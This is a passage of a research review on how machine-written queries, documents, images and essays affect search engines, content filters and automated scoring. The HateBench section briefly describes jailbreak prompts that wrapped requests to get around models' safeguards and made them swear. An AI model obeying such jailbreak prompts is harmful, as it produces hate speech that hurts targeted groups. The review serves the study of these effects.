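A search engine caches the results of recent queries and reuses them when the same query arrives again. Pezzuti and colleagues argue that this will work less well for agents, whose queries about one question overlap without being identical. The average word overlap was 35% on HotpotQA and 83% on Researchy Questions. They suggest reusing results for similar queries as well, but this risks false matches. *Cortex* (2025) gives the example of a cache that confuses "apple nutrition facts" with "Apple stock price analysis".

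Exact matching may still save work in some systems, since 30.5% of Search-R1's queries were copied. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 24 hours of activity in three deployed applications, including 141,376 sessions of a question-answering agent, and describes requests repeated across sessions as a large opportunity for caching.

Many engines also correct a query's spelling, guess its intent and add related words before searching, because people's queries are often short, ambiguous or misspelled. When the queries come from agents, spelling correction may mostly add delay, and an intent classifier that relies on question words will find fewer of them. Pezzuti and colleagues infer these problems from the wording of the queries. They did not test an intent classifier, and the Queryset has no relevance judgements for the agents' own queries, so the size of any loss in quality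 is unknown.

Search engine operators use clicks to learn which results people found useful. An agent's program collects results without clicking, so the log contains no such signal. The ranking metric NDCG gives less weight to later results because people tend to read from the top and stop. About 92% of the requests in the DeepResearchGym log asked for exactly one, five or ten documents, and an agent may read them all. If it does, the order of the documents may matter less than whether the right one is among them.

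### Lower scores and missing judgements

The organisers of a large test collection gather the top results for the test queries, and assessors judge only this pool. Standard measures count every document outside the pool as irrelevant, which is reasonable if new results come mostly from the pool. When machine-written queries score lower, the engine may have returned worse documents or good ones that nobody judged.

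*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine queries on UQV100. To build this collection, 263 crowd workers read descriptions of 100 situations and typed the queries they would use, 10,835 in all. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote 77,004 queries from the same descriptions. The models simulated a person's first query, so the results do not cover later steps of an agent's search.

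One description concerned a friend who had visited Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The table gives the BM25 results for each group of queries on the same web collection.

| Who wrote the queries | Judged share of top ten | nDCG@10 | bpref |
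|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models told to stay within the description | 0.74 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Models with no special instruction | 0.59 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models told to write as experts | 0.47 | 0.140 | 0.214 |

The two quality measures gave conflicting results for the expert-style queries. These queries scored worst on NDCG, which treats unjudged documents as irrelevant. They scored better than the human queries on bpref, which ignores unjudged documents and checks only whether judged relevant documents rank above judged irrelevant ones.

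Suppose five of an expert-style query's ten results have relevance judgements, and three of those five are relevant. The true number of relevant results could be from three to eight, but a measure that treats unjudged documents as irrelevant counts three. If a human query has nine judged results out of ten, five of them relevant, the true number is five or six, so either query could be the better one.

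Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' queries retrieved relevant documents that the original pool had missed. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody judged those documents, and bpref ignores unjudged documents even if they are useless. The rise in bpref also disappeared when a neural model re-ranked the results, with human queries scoring 0.209 and the models' queries 0.140 to 0.187. The experiment shows that the original pool is not enough to determine which queries work better.

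The rankings also differed greatly. Rank-biased overlap compares two ranked lists, with more weight on the top, and runs from 0 for no shared documents to 1 for identical lists. It averaged 0.23 between human and machine queries when the models had to stay within the description, and 0.10 when they wrote as experts. Some of this gap is normal, since two people's queries for the same task can also retrieve quite different documents.

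A model may be able to produce the answer before it searches, which could explain the difference. Ma and colleagues therefore looked for terms that appeared in relevant documents but not in the description or any human query. These terms made up 7.4% of the models' specific vocabulary, but their density explained less than 2% of the variation in scores after controlling for the prompt and query length. Most of the shift came from broader differences in wording.

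The choice of queries can also change which search system looks best. Ma and colleagues ranked three keyword-based systems on each topic, once with human queries and once with machine ones, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average τ was 0.49 for machine queries that stayed within the description and 0.31 for expert-style ones. The measure is coarse with only three systems, but a team that used human queries to choose a system might choose a different one with machine queries.

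### Evidence that some retrievers do worse

Meng and colleagues tested whether agents' queries hurt retrieval on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. For each question, human annotators had verified the supporting documents. Recall was the share of these documents that an agent found over all its searches. Meng and colleagues also measured how often the agent's final answer was right, which does not depend on the annotators' judgments of documents.

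When searching passages from these documents, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did best with BM25, with a recall of 0.616 and an accuracy of 0.572, compared with 0.470 and 0.417 with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B. SPLADE-v3, a neural retriever that assigns learned weights to words, fell between the two. The agent's quoted keywords suited BM25, while many neural retrievers are trained largely on natural questions.

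To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite each query as a question, using the agent's latest reasoning as context. Accuracy rose from 0.417 to 0.459 with Qwen3-Embed-8B and from 0.516 to 0.557 with SPLADE-v3, but fell slightly with BM25, from 0.572 to 0.557. Rewriting the query without the reasoning brought little or no gain, so the improvement may come partly from the added context. In one case without the reasoning, the model turned the query "61,880" football attendance into "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which asks about the number instead of the match. The decline with BM25 suggests that the form of the query matters too, since extra context alone should have helped every retriever.

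The keywords also misled a re-ranker that writes out its reasoning before scoring a passage. When a query contained "radiation" and "protein" as separate keywords, the re-ranker treated them as one phrase and gave an irrelevant passage a score of 0.999.

These results support the claim that retrieval gets worse for some combinations of agent and retriever. They do not show that agents search worse than people would, because no person wrote queries for the same questions. *Agentic-R* (2026) provides further evidence that the mismatch hurts performance. Its retriever, trained on agents' own queries, improved the agents' answers and reduced the number of searches they needed.

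### Vocabulary matching

BM25's success with quoted keywords fits a more general principle, that term-based retrievers favour documents whose vocabulary resembles the query's. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* proves a version of it for query likelihood, a method that scores a document by adding up the logarithms of the query words' probabilities in that document:

average score ≤ −KL(Q ‖ D) − H(Q)

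Q is the distribution of words in the queries and D is the distribution in the documents. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. H(Q) depends only on the queries, so the ceiling on the average score is highest when documents use words in the same proportions as queries.

Suppose that people write "car" 80% of the time and "automobile" 20% in both queries and documents, while machine-written documents use each word half the time. The ceiling here is the average natural log of the probability of the query's word, given how often the documents use each word. For human queries, it is −0.50 with human documents and −0.69 with machine-written ones. If machine-written queries also use each word half the time, the ceiling for them is −0.92 with human documents and −0.69 with machine-written ones, so machine-written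 documents now have the higher ceiling.

The proof treats queries and documents as independent draws, although the documents that matter most in search are those related to the query. It also gives an upper bound on scores, and actual scores may fall below it by different amounts for human-written and machine-written documents. The paper extends the result to BM25 and two other methods, then tests it on eight collections rewritten by Llama 3, using both the original queries and GPT-4 rewrites of them.

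With human queries, all four methods ranked human documents higher on average in all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, this preference shrank in all 32 combinations of method and collection and reversed in 16. For example, BM25's preference on HotpotQA went from +0.118 to −0.016, on a scale where +1 means a complete preference for human documents. Across collections and query types, the preference correlated at 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the method, with how much better the human documents' vocabulary matched the query than the machine documents' did. These correlations don't measure which document answers the query better.

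The principle predicts that human queries will on average score lower against a machine-written corpus than against a human one. If every document is machine-written, the ranking may not change, because all the documents may lose about the same amount. But an engine that discards documents below a fixed score would return fewer results. A relevant document could also drop in the ranking if it used a synonym for the searcher's word.

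### Matched and mismatched query writers, document writers and rankers

Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, measured ranking quality on human, machine-written and mixed sets of documents. The documents came from competitions in which students and automated editors revised short texts over several rounds to raise their rank. The rankers used word matching (lexical), embeddings (semantic) or language models. The queries came from people or from programs of the same three types.

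With human queries, the lexical rankers scored an nDCG@1 of 92.6 out of 100 on human documents and 91.8 on machine-written ones, a small drop in the predicted direction. With GPT-3.5's queries, the scores were 92.7 and 92.1. Scores were lower on mixed sets, at about 90 for both kinds of query.

Using the same model to supply the queries and rank the documents helped in some cases. On human documents, Contriever scored 92.2 with queries it had selected itself, 91.7 with human queries and 90.5 with queries by Llama 3.1. On mixed documents, it scored 89.8 with the queries it had selected and 88.2 with Llama's. On machine-written documents, using the same model for both gave no advantage, and GPT-3.5's queries produced the highest score.

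The small differences are partly due to the design of the test. Each query had only five candidate documents, and most were relevant, so even a poor ranker could often put a relevant one first. The human-only and machine-only sets apparently contained only two or three documents per query, which may explain some of the lower scores on mixed sets.

Matching mattered much more when programs edited documents to raise their rank. Nachimovsky and colleagues divided the number of places a document gained by the most it could have gained, so a rise from fourth to second scores 2/3. The table shows the average for each combination of editor and ranker.

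| Who edited the document | BM25 ranker | Contriever ranker | Gemma ranker | Llama ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| Lexical program | 0.430 | 0.253 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| Contriever-based program | 0.269 | 0.363 | 0.226 | 0.094 |
| Gemma | 0.217 | 0.273 | 0.497 | 0.280 |
| Llama | 0.084 | 0.268 | 0.354 | 0.640 |

For every ranker in the table, the matching editor gained the most. Two different language models were a better match than a language model and BM25, but each still did best with itself. The team tuned each automated editor's settings for the ranker it was tested with, so the figures probably overstate the advantage of a machine-written page whose author was not trying to rank higher.

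The team also simulated competitions in which four automated editors revised their documents over four rounds while a fifth document stayed unchanged. With lexical rankers, the unchanged document finished at an average rank of 3.26 when the queries were also lexical, 2.99 when a language model wrote them and 2.79 when people did. The researchers concluded that editors have a harder time manipulating the ranking when the query writer and ranker are mismatched. Their other results fit this less well, because the unchanged document ranked worse with lexical queries than with matched ones under semantic rankers (3.45 versus 3.33) and slightly worse under language-model rankers.

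## Filters and classifiers on machine-written content

A filter can let harmful content through (a miss), which harms the people who see it or are attacked by it, or block harmless content (a false alarm), which harms the people who wrote or needed it. Even when nobody is trying to evade the filter, machine-generated input can make one kind of error rarer and the other more common, and a single score can hide this change.

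### Hate-speech detectors on text from six models

Researchers have measured hate speech in the most detail. For the HateBench benchmark, Shen and colleagues collected text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four open models (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). They used six short prompts, such as "Say something good about" or "Say something toxic about", for each of 34 identity groups. They ran each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which add instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards.

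Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 outputs, and a third settled disagreements. They followed the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or other identity. After they removed 3,178 refusals, 7,838 texts remained, 3,641 of them hateful. The jailbreak prompts produced 91% of the hateful texts.

The team ran eight detectors on this collection. Six are open models trained mostly on human posts, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments. The other two are commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation. The table gives macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

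| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | All six models | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.821 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.785 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.782 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.755 | 0.558 |
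| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.543 |

Every detector did worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. Detectors nearly always did better on machine text than on human posts. Of the 48 combinations of detector and generator, only Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT did worse than the same detector on human posts.

### False alarms on harmless GPT-4 text

Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Combined with the F1 scores and the number of texts in each class, these figures imply that it missed about 6% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 2% of GPT-4's. Its lower score on GPT-4's texts therefore came from flagging harmless texts as hateful.

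The share of hateful texts also fell, from 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts to 31% of the GPT-4 texts. If Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, its macro F1 on the GPT-4 texts would have been about 0.84. This shift therefore explains about 0.04 of the drop from 0.878 to 0.621, and the false alarms explain the rest.

Perspective flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues attribute the higher rate for GPT-4 partly to its less readable and more varied prose, and partly to its profanity. The flag rates support the second explanation, since they are close to the shares of texts that contained profanity, 53% for GPT-4 and 17% for GPT-3.5. Similar shares don't prove that Perspective flagged the texts with profanity, but a match for both models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

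The swearing came largely from the experiment's prompts. Both jailbreak prompts told the model to swear in every sentence, and half of the requests inside them were for positive or neutral statements, so a model that followed both instructions would write positive or neutral statements full of swear words. GPT-4 may simply have followed the instructions more closely than GPT-3.5.

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with text from newer and more capable models. Their data show more directly that several detectors treat profanity as a sign of hate, a mistake these detectors would probably also make with a person who swears while praising a friend. TweetHate's score fell by only 0.016, so harmless profanity does not mislead every detector. None of the prompts asked for a polite customer-service reply, so the results are weak evidence of how detectors would score one from GPT-4.

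The errors also varied with the group that the texts discussed. On human posts, Perspective scored higher for posts about gay people (0.804) than for posts about straight people (0.757). On machine text, it scored lower for gay people (0.667) than for straight people (0.834). The team found that "gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. A detector that reacts to the word itself is likely to block supportive messages about gay people.

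### Whether machine text is easier to judge

The higher scores on machine text are not enough to conclude that machine-written hate is easier to detect, because different groups labelled the two sets of texts. The human posts came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter labelled by thousands of paid crowd workers. Three specialists labelled the machine texts. Part of the gap may therefore reflect different ideas of what counts as hate.

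The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model asked to say something good or toxic about a group usually produces a clear case. Real comments include sarcasm, quoted insults and replies that make sense only within a conversation. Results on other human-written collections support this explanation. Moderation scored 0.632 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and 0.999 on HateCheck, a set of sentences that people wrote as tests. Perspective scored 0.679 on the corpus and 0.862 on a set of Wikipedia comments. The comparison with machine text therefore depends heavily on the choice of human texts, although the commercial detectors may have trained on some of these collections.

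Class balance also affects F1, because F1 includes precision. Perspective's recall on the machine texts was 0.867, and it flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. Since 46% of the texts were hateful, this gives a macro F1 of 0.82. The same error rates would give 0.75 if only 20% were hateful. A lower share of hate among the human posts could therefore account for part of the gap, even if Perspective handled both kinds of text equally well.

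Another reason, Shen and colleagues suggest, is that the machine texts may lie in a region that the detectors already handle well. On a two-dimensional map of the texts, human posts were more scattered and partly overlapped with machine ones, which agrees with other evidence that machine texts cluster tightly. However, such maps distort distances and cannot show whether a cluster lies where a detector is accurate. A fairer test would give people and models the same requests and have the same annotators label all the answers without knowing who wrote them. Until someone runs one, the results support the narrower claim that detectors built on human posts can catch most of the blatant hate speech that these models write.

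### A replication with newer models

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the six original generators and three newer ones (GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B-Instruct). It broadly confirmed the ranking of detectors, but changed the generated texts, the source of the labels, the thresholds and the way of scoring, each of which affects the comparison differently.

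The biggest change was in how much hate speech the models produced. GPT-4 had produced 321 hateful texts for HateBench and now produced none. GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b also produced none, and each refused about 83% of the requests. Only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on GPT-3.5, and the number of hateful texts from that model fell from 1,079 to 455. Mistral's model produced hate speech in 68% of its outputs.

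When a set of texts contains no hate, a detector's recall cannot be measured, and every text it flags is a false alarm. The new outputs therefore cannot show whether detectors miss more hate from GPT-4 or GPT-5-nano. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors do worse on newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. For GPT-5-nano, that conclusion can apply only to false alarms. False alarms matter to a company that filters such a model's replies, because almost everything the filter blocks will be harmless, and users will lose those replies.

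The second change was that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labeled nearly all of the sixteen thousand outputs, which were too many for the team to label by hand. On the original HateBench texts, its labels agreed with the human ones in 86.4% of cases. It labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 for hateful texts was 0.865, about the same as that of the best detector in the original study, so it was no more accurate than some of the detectors it was used to grade.

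Errors in the labels can raise a detector's score if the detector makes the same errors. For example, if the labeller and the detector both mistake a profane compliment for hate, the false alarm counts as a correct detection. OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-Moderation, scored 0.838 on the human-labelled texts and 0.891 on the new collection, while TweetHate's score fell from 0.844 to 0.824. Becker and colleagues suspect that omni-Moderation benefited because OpenAI also built the labeller. The texts changed as well, so the scores alone can't confirm this.

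The team also checked 100 outputs from each generator by hand. For GPT-4, 17 of the 100 were refusals that GPT-5-mini had labelled as harmless answers. Filters pass refusals easily, so leaving them in makes the false-alarm rate look lower. All 200 labels checked for GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b were correct, so the finding that those two models produced no hate is fairly secure.

The third change was to the thresholds, which the original paper did not state. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. Detoxify (Unbiased) had a recall of 0.917 on the original texts, compared with 0.760 in the first study, probably because of the new threshold. Choosing a threshold on the same texts used to evaluate a detector makes it look better than it would in use, and an operator without labelled machine text could not choose one this way.

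With the new thresholds, almost every detector also flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that called them "awesome". The original thresholds had hidden this problem. Perspective flagged 508 harmless texts about this group and only 87 hateful ones. That total exceeds the benchmark's average of about 230 texts per group, so it probably includes human posts. Either way, these errors harm people who write positively about themselves or their friends.

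The last change was in how the score was calculated. The replication's figures match the F1 for hateful texts alone, while the original study averaged the F1 for the hateful and harmless classes. This difference seems to explain why Perspective appeared to improve on GPT-3.5's text, from 0.878 to 0.933. For hateful texts alone, the original study's figures imply an F1 of 0.93 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.61 on GPT-4's, where the replication reports 0.613. Perspective therefore appears to have performed almost identically in both studies on these two generators.

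The same difference widens the gap between machine and human text. Perspective's score on the human posts fell from 0.679 to 0.484, but F1 for hateful texts alone is especially sensitive to the share of texts that are hateful. In the example above, cutting that share from 46% to 20% lowers F1 from 0.82 to 0.63. The replication therefore confirms the direction of the original result but provides little evidence of its size.

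### Fake-news detectors and machine style

A common kind of fake-news detector labels an article real or fake from its text alone. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a detector can learn to treat machine style as a sign of falsehood. The team started with human-written real and fake articles, mostly celebrity stories, and had ChatGPT write one new fake article from the title and description of each human-written fake. They then trained ten detectors on human-written real news and on fakes from both sources.

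On the celebrity stories, the detectors caught between 98% and almost 100% of the fakes written by ChatGPT but only 56% to 78% of those written by humans. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. Two of them checked paired samples and rated the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals. The detectors wrongly classified 42% to 76% of these paraphrases as fake.

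The result probably comes from the training data, in which every machine-written article was fake, so a detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. When the team added paraphrased real news to the training set, the detectors correctly classified 89% to 95% of the paraphrases and also caught more of the human-written fakes. Retrievers can learn a similar shortcut from their training examples.

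Training a detector only on human-written news gives it no incentive to learn this shortcut. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) tested this by varying the mix of training articles. A detector trained only on human-written articles separated real from fake machine-written news almost as well as it separated real from fake human-written news. It caught fakes written by ChatGPT somewhat more often than those written by humans, so a fluent style did not help ChatGPT's fakes evade detection.

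When authorship correlated with truth in the training data, the detector used authorship as a shortcut. With a third of the fake training articles written by ChatGPT and all the real ones by people, it caught about 99% of ChatGPT's fakes but wrongly labelled many more paraphrases of real news as fake. When the real news came only from ChatGPT and the fakes only from people, it caught just 4.4% of ChatGPT's fakes, because it had learned to treat machine style as a sign of real news. Adding some of ChatGPT's fakes to the training set raised that to 98%.

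A change of topic could reduce detectors' accuracy more than a change from human to machine authorship. When Su and colleagues moved the human-trained detectors from celebrity stories to political news, one based on the language model RoBERTa lost 52 percentage points of accuracy on human-written real news. It lost only about 6 points on machine paraphrases of real news. The political test set had only 97 human-written real articles, and two of the five detectors lost fewer than 8 points on them.

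*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which detectors built for human-written fake news were much less accurate on machine-written fake news. Su's two studies reported good results, but in both, ChatGPT wrote all the machine text and most of the articles concerned celebrities, so the results may not extend to other generators and subjects.

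General-purpose language models can also judge news, and style seems to affect them less. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) gave four recent models 50 real entertainment articles, both as published and rewritten in a harder news style. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. It switched from real to fake on seven articles and from fake to real on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five articles fake in each version, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled one more rewrite than original as fake. The test varied style rather than authorship, so it is only indirect evidence about machine-written news.

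When a detector misses a fake article, readers may believe it. When it rejects a true article because a model helped write it, the publisher loses readers and fewer people see accurate news. This second error can affect newspapers as well as fringe websites, since *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) finds such use across the American press. Because newspapers rarely disclose it, a platform usually cannot tell from their labels which articles a detector might wrongly reject.

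### Image-safety classifiers

Websites and image generators use classifiers to catch sexual, violent and hateful pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these classifiers on about 10,000 images. The real images came from LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. The team searched both sources with the same list of unsafe keywords and labelled the results by hand. The table shows F1 for sexual content, the category that most of the classifiers cover.

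| Classifier | Training images | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter (Stable Diffusion's own filter) | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

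The classifiers trained on real images did worse on generated ones, while the classifier trained on generated images did better on them. The general-purpose models, which answer questions about pictures, had mixed results. Performance also depended on the category of image. The score of Q16, a classifier trained on real images, fell from 0.641 on real hateful images to 0.336 on generated ones, but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking images.

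The difference in the share of unsafe images is unlikely to explain the losses. Across all categories, 44% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 36% of the real ones, and a higher share normally raises F1. The balance may differ in individual categories, though.

The errors included both misses and false alarms. Qu and colleagues traced many of the misses to generated images that showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting, or that combined four or nine small pictures in a grid. The classifiers often passed both kinds as safe, but they rarely missed realistic nudity.

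To test whether these features caused the misses, the team took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to give each one an oil-painting style at six strengths, and they also arranged copies in grids of three sizes. After they discarded versions whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style became stronger and the grids became larger. Because the team had chosen only photographs that the classifiers got right, changes could only lower accuracy, but random errors would not explain why stronger changes lowered it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 17 originals.

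A missed image harms the people who see it and sometimes the person it shows, as when AI-generated sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024. False alarms affect people who make harmless pictures, including artists. What counts as unsafe is partly a policy choice. Qu and colleagues counted a painted nude as unsafe if a photograph with the same content would be, but acknowledged that this is an open question. A platform that allows artistic nudity would count some misses under this rule as correct decisions. Their annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

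## Automated scores for machine-written work

A program that marks essays cannot directly assess an author's reasoning, so it uses features it can count, such as spelling errors and word length, as proxies. These can work well on human writing because people who think carefully often write carefully too. A text generator can produce careful writing with no such reasoning behind it, and the score is then too high. A scorer that is itself a language model can also err by overrating text that resembles its own output.

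### Why a proxy might stop working

Developers build a scorer from features that correlated with quality in human writing. If the students with the best arguments also made the fewest comma errors, the scorer gives higher scores to essays with fewer comma errors. Some features are part of quality as well as evidence of it. The marking guide for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for postgraduate applicants, explicitly rewards correct English, so a clean essay deserves some credit whoever wrote it. The worry is the extra credit a scorer gives when it treats clean prose as a sign of clear thinking.

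Such features went with quality partly because they took skill or effort. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. An observer can learn something about people's ability from an action that takes effort, time or money if able people find it easier than others do. For example, a programmer who understands a job can write a letter about it in two minutes, while one who doesn't would need longer and will probably send a stock letter. But not every link depends on effort. A complicated scientific result may need complicated sentences, however easy they are to write.

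Generators now supply fluent, tailored text at almost no cost. Whether this makes tailoring useless as a feature depends on who uses them. As an invented example, suppose 100 strong and 100 weak candidates apply for a job, and 60 of the strong and 20 of the weak tailor their letters by hand. Strong applicants then wrote 75% of the tailored letters. If everyone starts using a generator that tailors every letter, that share falls to 50%, and tailoring no longer helps the employer distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. If all the strong applicants use it and none of the weak ones do, the share rises to 100 out of 120, or 83%, and tailoring becomes a better sign of a strong applicant.

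The relation between tailoring and applicant strength can also reverse. Suppose that 10 more strong applicants and 70 more weak ones now tailor their letters. Strong applicants then submitted 70 of the 160 tailored letters, or 44%, but 30 of the 40 untailored ones, or 75%. A scorer that still rewards tailoring would rank the applicants in the wrong order. This is concept shift, since the same letter should now get a different score. Such a change is possible when writing takes little effort, but finding out whether it has happened, and in which direction, requires data on real authors.

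### GRE essays and the e-rater engine

The GRE programme marks essays with both trained raters and e-rater, an automated engine from the testing organisation ETS. ETS calibrated e-rater on human essays, where its scores agree well with the raters'. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested it on essays by ten language models. They asked each model for 100 essays of about 500 words on each of two GRE questions, and collected 2,000 in all. GRE raters and e-rater both marked every essay from 0 to 6, and the raters did not know that models had written them.

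| Generator | Trained raters | e-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The engine gave higher marks than the raters to every generator. It ranked the generators in the same order as the raters did, except that it swapped GPT-4o and Gemini, so its features still indicated quality to some extent. For nine of the ten generators, the error was mostly an upward shift of 0.3 to 0.8 marks. The error was much larger for the original Llama model. The raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, which the GRE guide describes as seriously flawed or worse, while the engine gave 78.5%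 of them a 4 or higher.

The features the engine reports help explain this. Four of them count errors in grammar, mechanics (such as punctuation and capital letters), usage (such as wrong articles) and style (such as repeated words). "Organization" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, which are passages with a single function, such as making a supporting point. "Development" is the logarithm of their average length, and "word complexity" is the average length of words. The table compares essays from three generators with 200 essays that students wrote in 2021. Error scores closer to zero mean fewer errors, and the two columns on discourse units convert the logarithms back to approximate counts.

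| Author | Mechanics | Usage | Discourse units | Words per unit | Letters per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | −0.103 | −0.076 | 8 | 73 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | −0.050 | −0.035 | 12 | 44 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −0.048 | −0.059 | 10 | 46 | 6.1 |
| Llama (13B) | −0.036 | −0.041 | 6 | 84 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o and Gemini made fewer mechanical and usage errors than the students and wrote essays with more discourse units and longer words. The students did better only on development. Grammar scores hardly differed, and eight of the ten generators did worse than the students on style, so those two features probably contribute little. How much each of the other features adds depends on its weight in the engine's formula, which can't be determined from the averages.

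Llama's high scores seem to come from a different combination, few errors and very long discourse units. It is a base model, with no training as an assistant, and it produced fewer discourse units and shorter words than the students. The engine measures how long a unit is but not whether the words in it develop an argument. Zhong and colleagues likewise describe machine essays in general as nearly faultless in language but shallow in meaning.

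The gap between the engine's and the raters' scores varies because surface features differ much less between generators than content does. Across the ten generators, the engine's average scores span 1.3 marks and the raters' span 3.0. The gap tends to be larger for generators with worse content, but the surface features matter too. The raters scored Gemini's essays highest, while the engine scored them below GPT-4o's, perhaps because Gemini made more usage errors and wrote fewer units.

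The comparison covers only machine essays, so it does not show how far the same raters would have differed from the engine on student essays that year. If the raters were marking strictly, part of the half-mark offset has nothing to do with authorship, but strictness could not explain a gap of 2.2 marks. The comparison is also limited to models from 2023 and 2024 and to essays without human editing. Better models did not reliably shrink the gap, which was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.

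### Complex prose and the quality of papers

A scientific paper's prose can mislead readers as well as programs. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and the social-science archive SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024 (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, 2025). They compared word frequencies in older abstracts with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, then used the difference to identify papers whose authors had probably used a language model.

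They measured complexity with the Flesch reading-ease formula, reversing its sign so that higher means harder to read:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51, and one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, where a lower score means more complex text. To measure quality, the team recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

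Among papers without signs of a language model, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in all three archives, but among papers with such signs it went with a lower chance. LLM-assisted papers were also more complex on average, so many of them had the high complexity that used to be a good sign. The reversal also appeared when the team measured syllables per word, promotional language or the share of present participial clauses, which GPT-4o greatly overuses, and it held after they controlled for month and field.

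Publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality, because good papers can take longer. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore checked their result against 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The referees' scores showed the same reversal, so slow journals are unlikely to be the cause.

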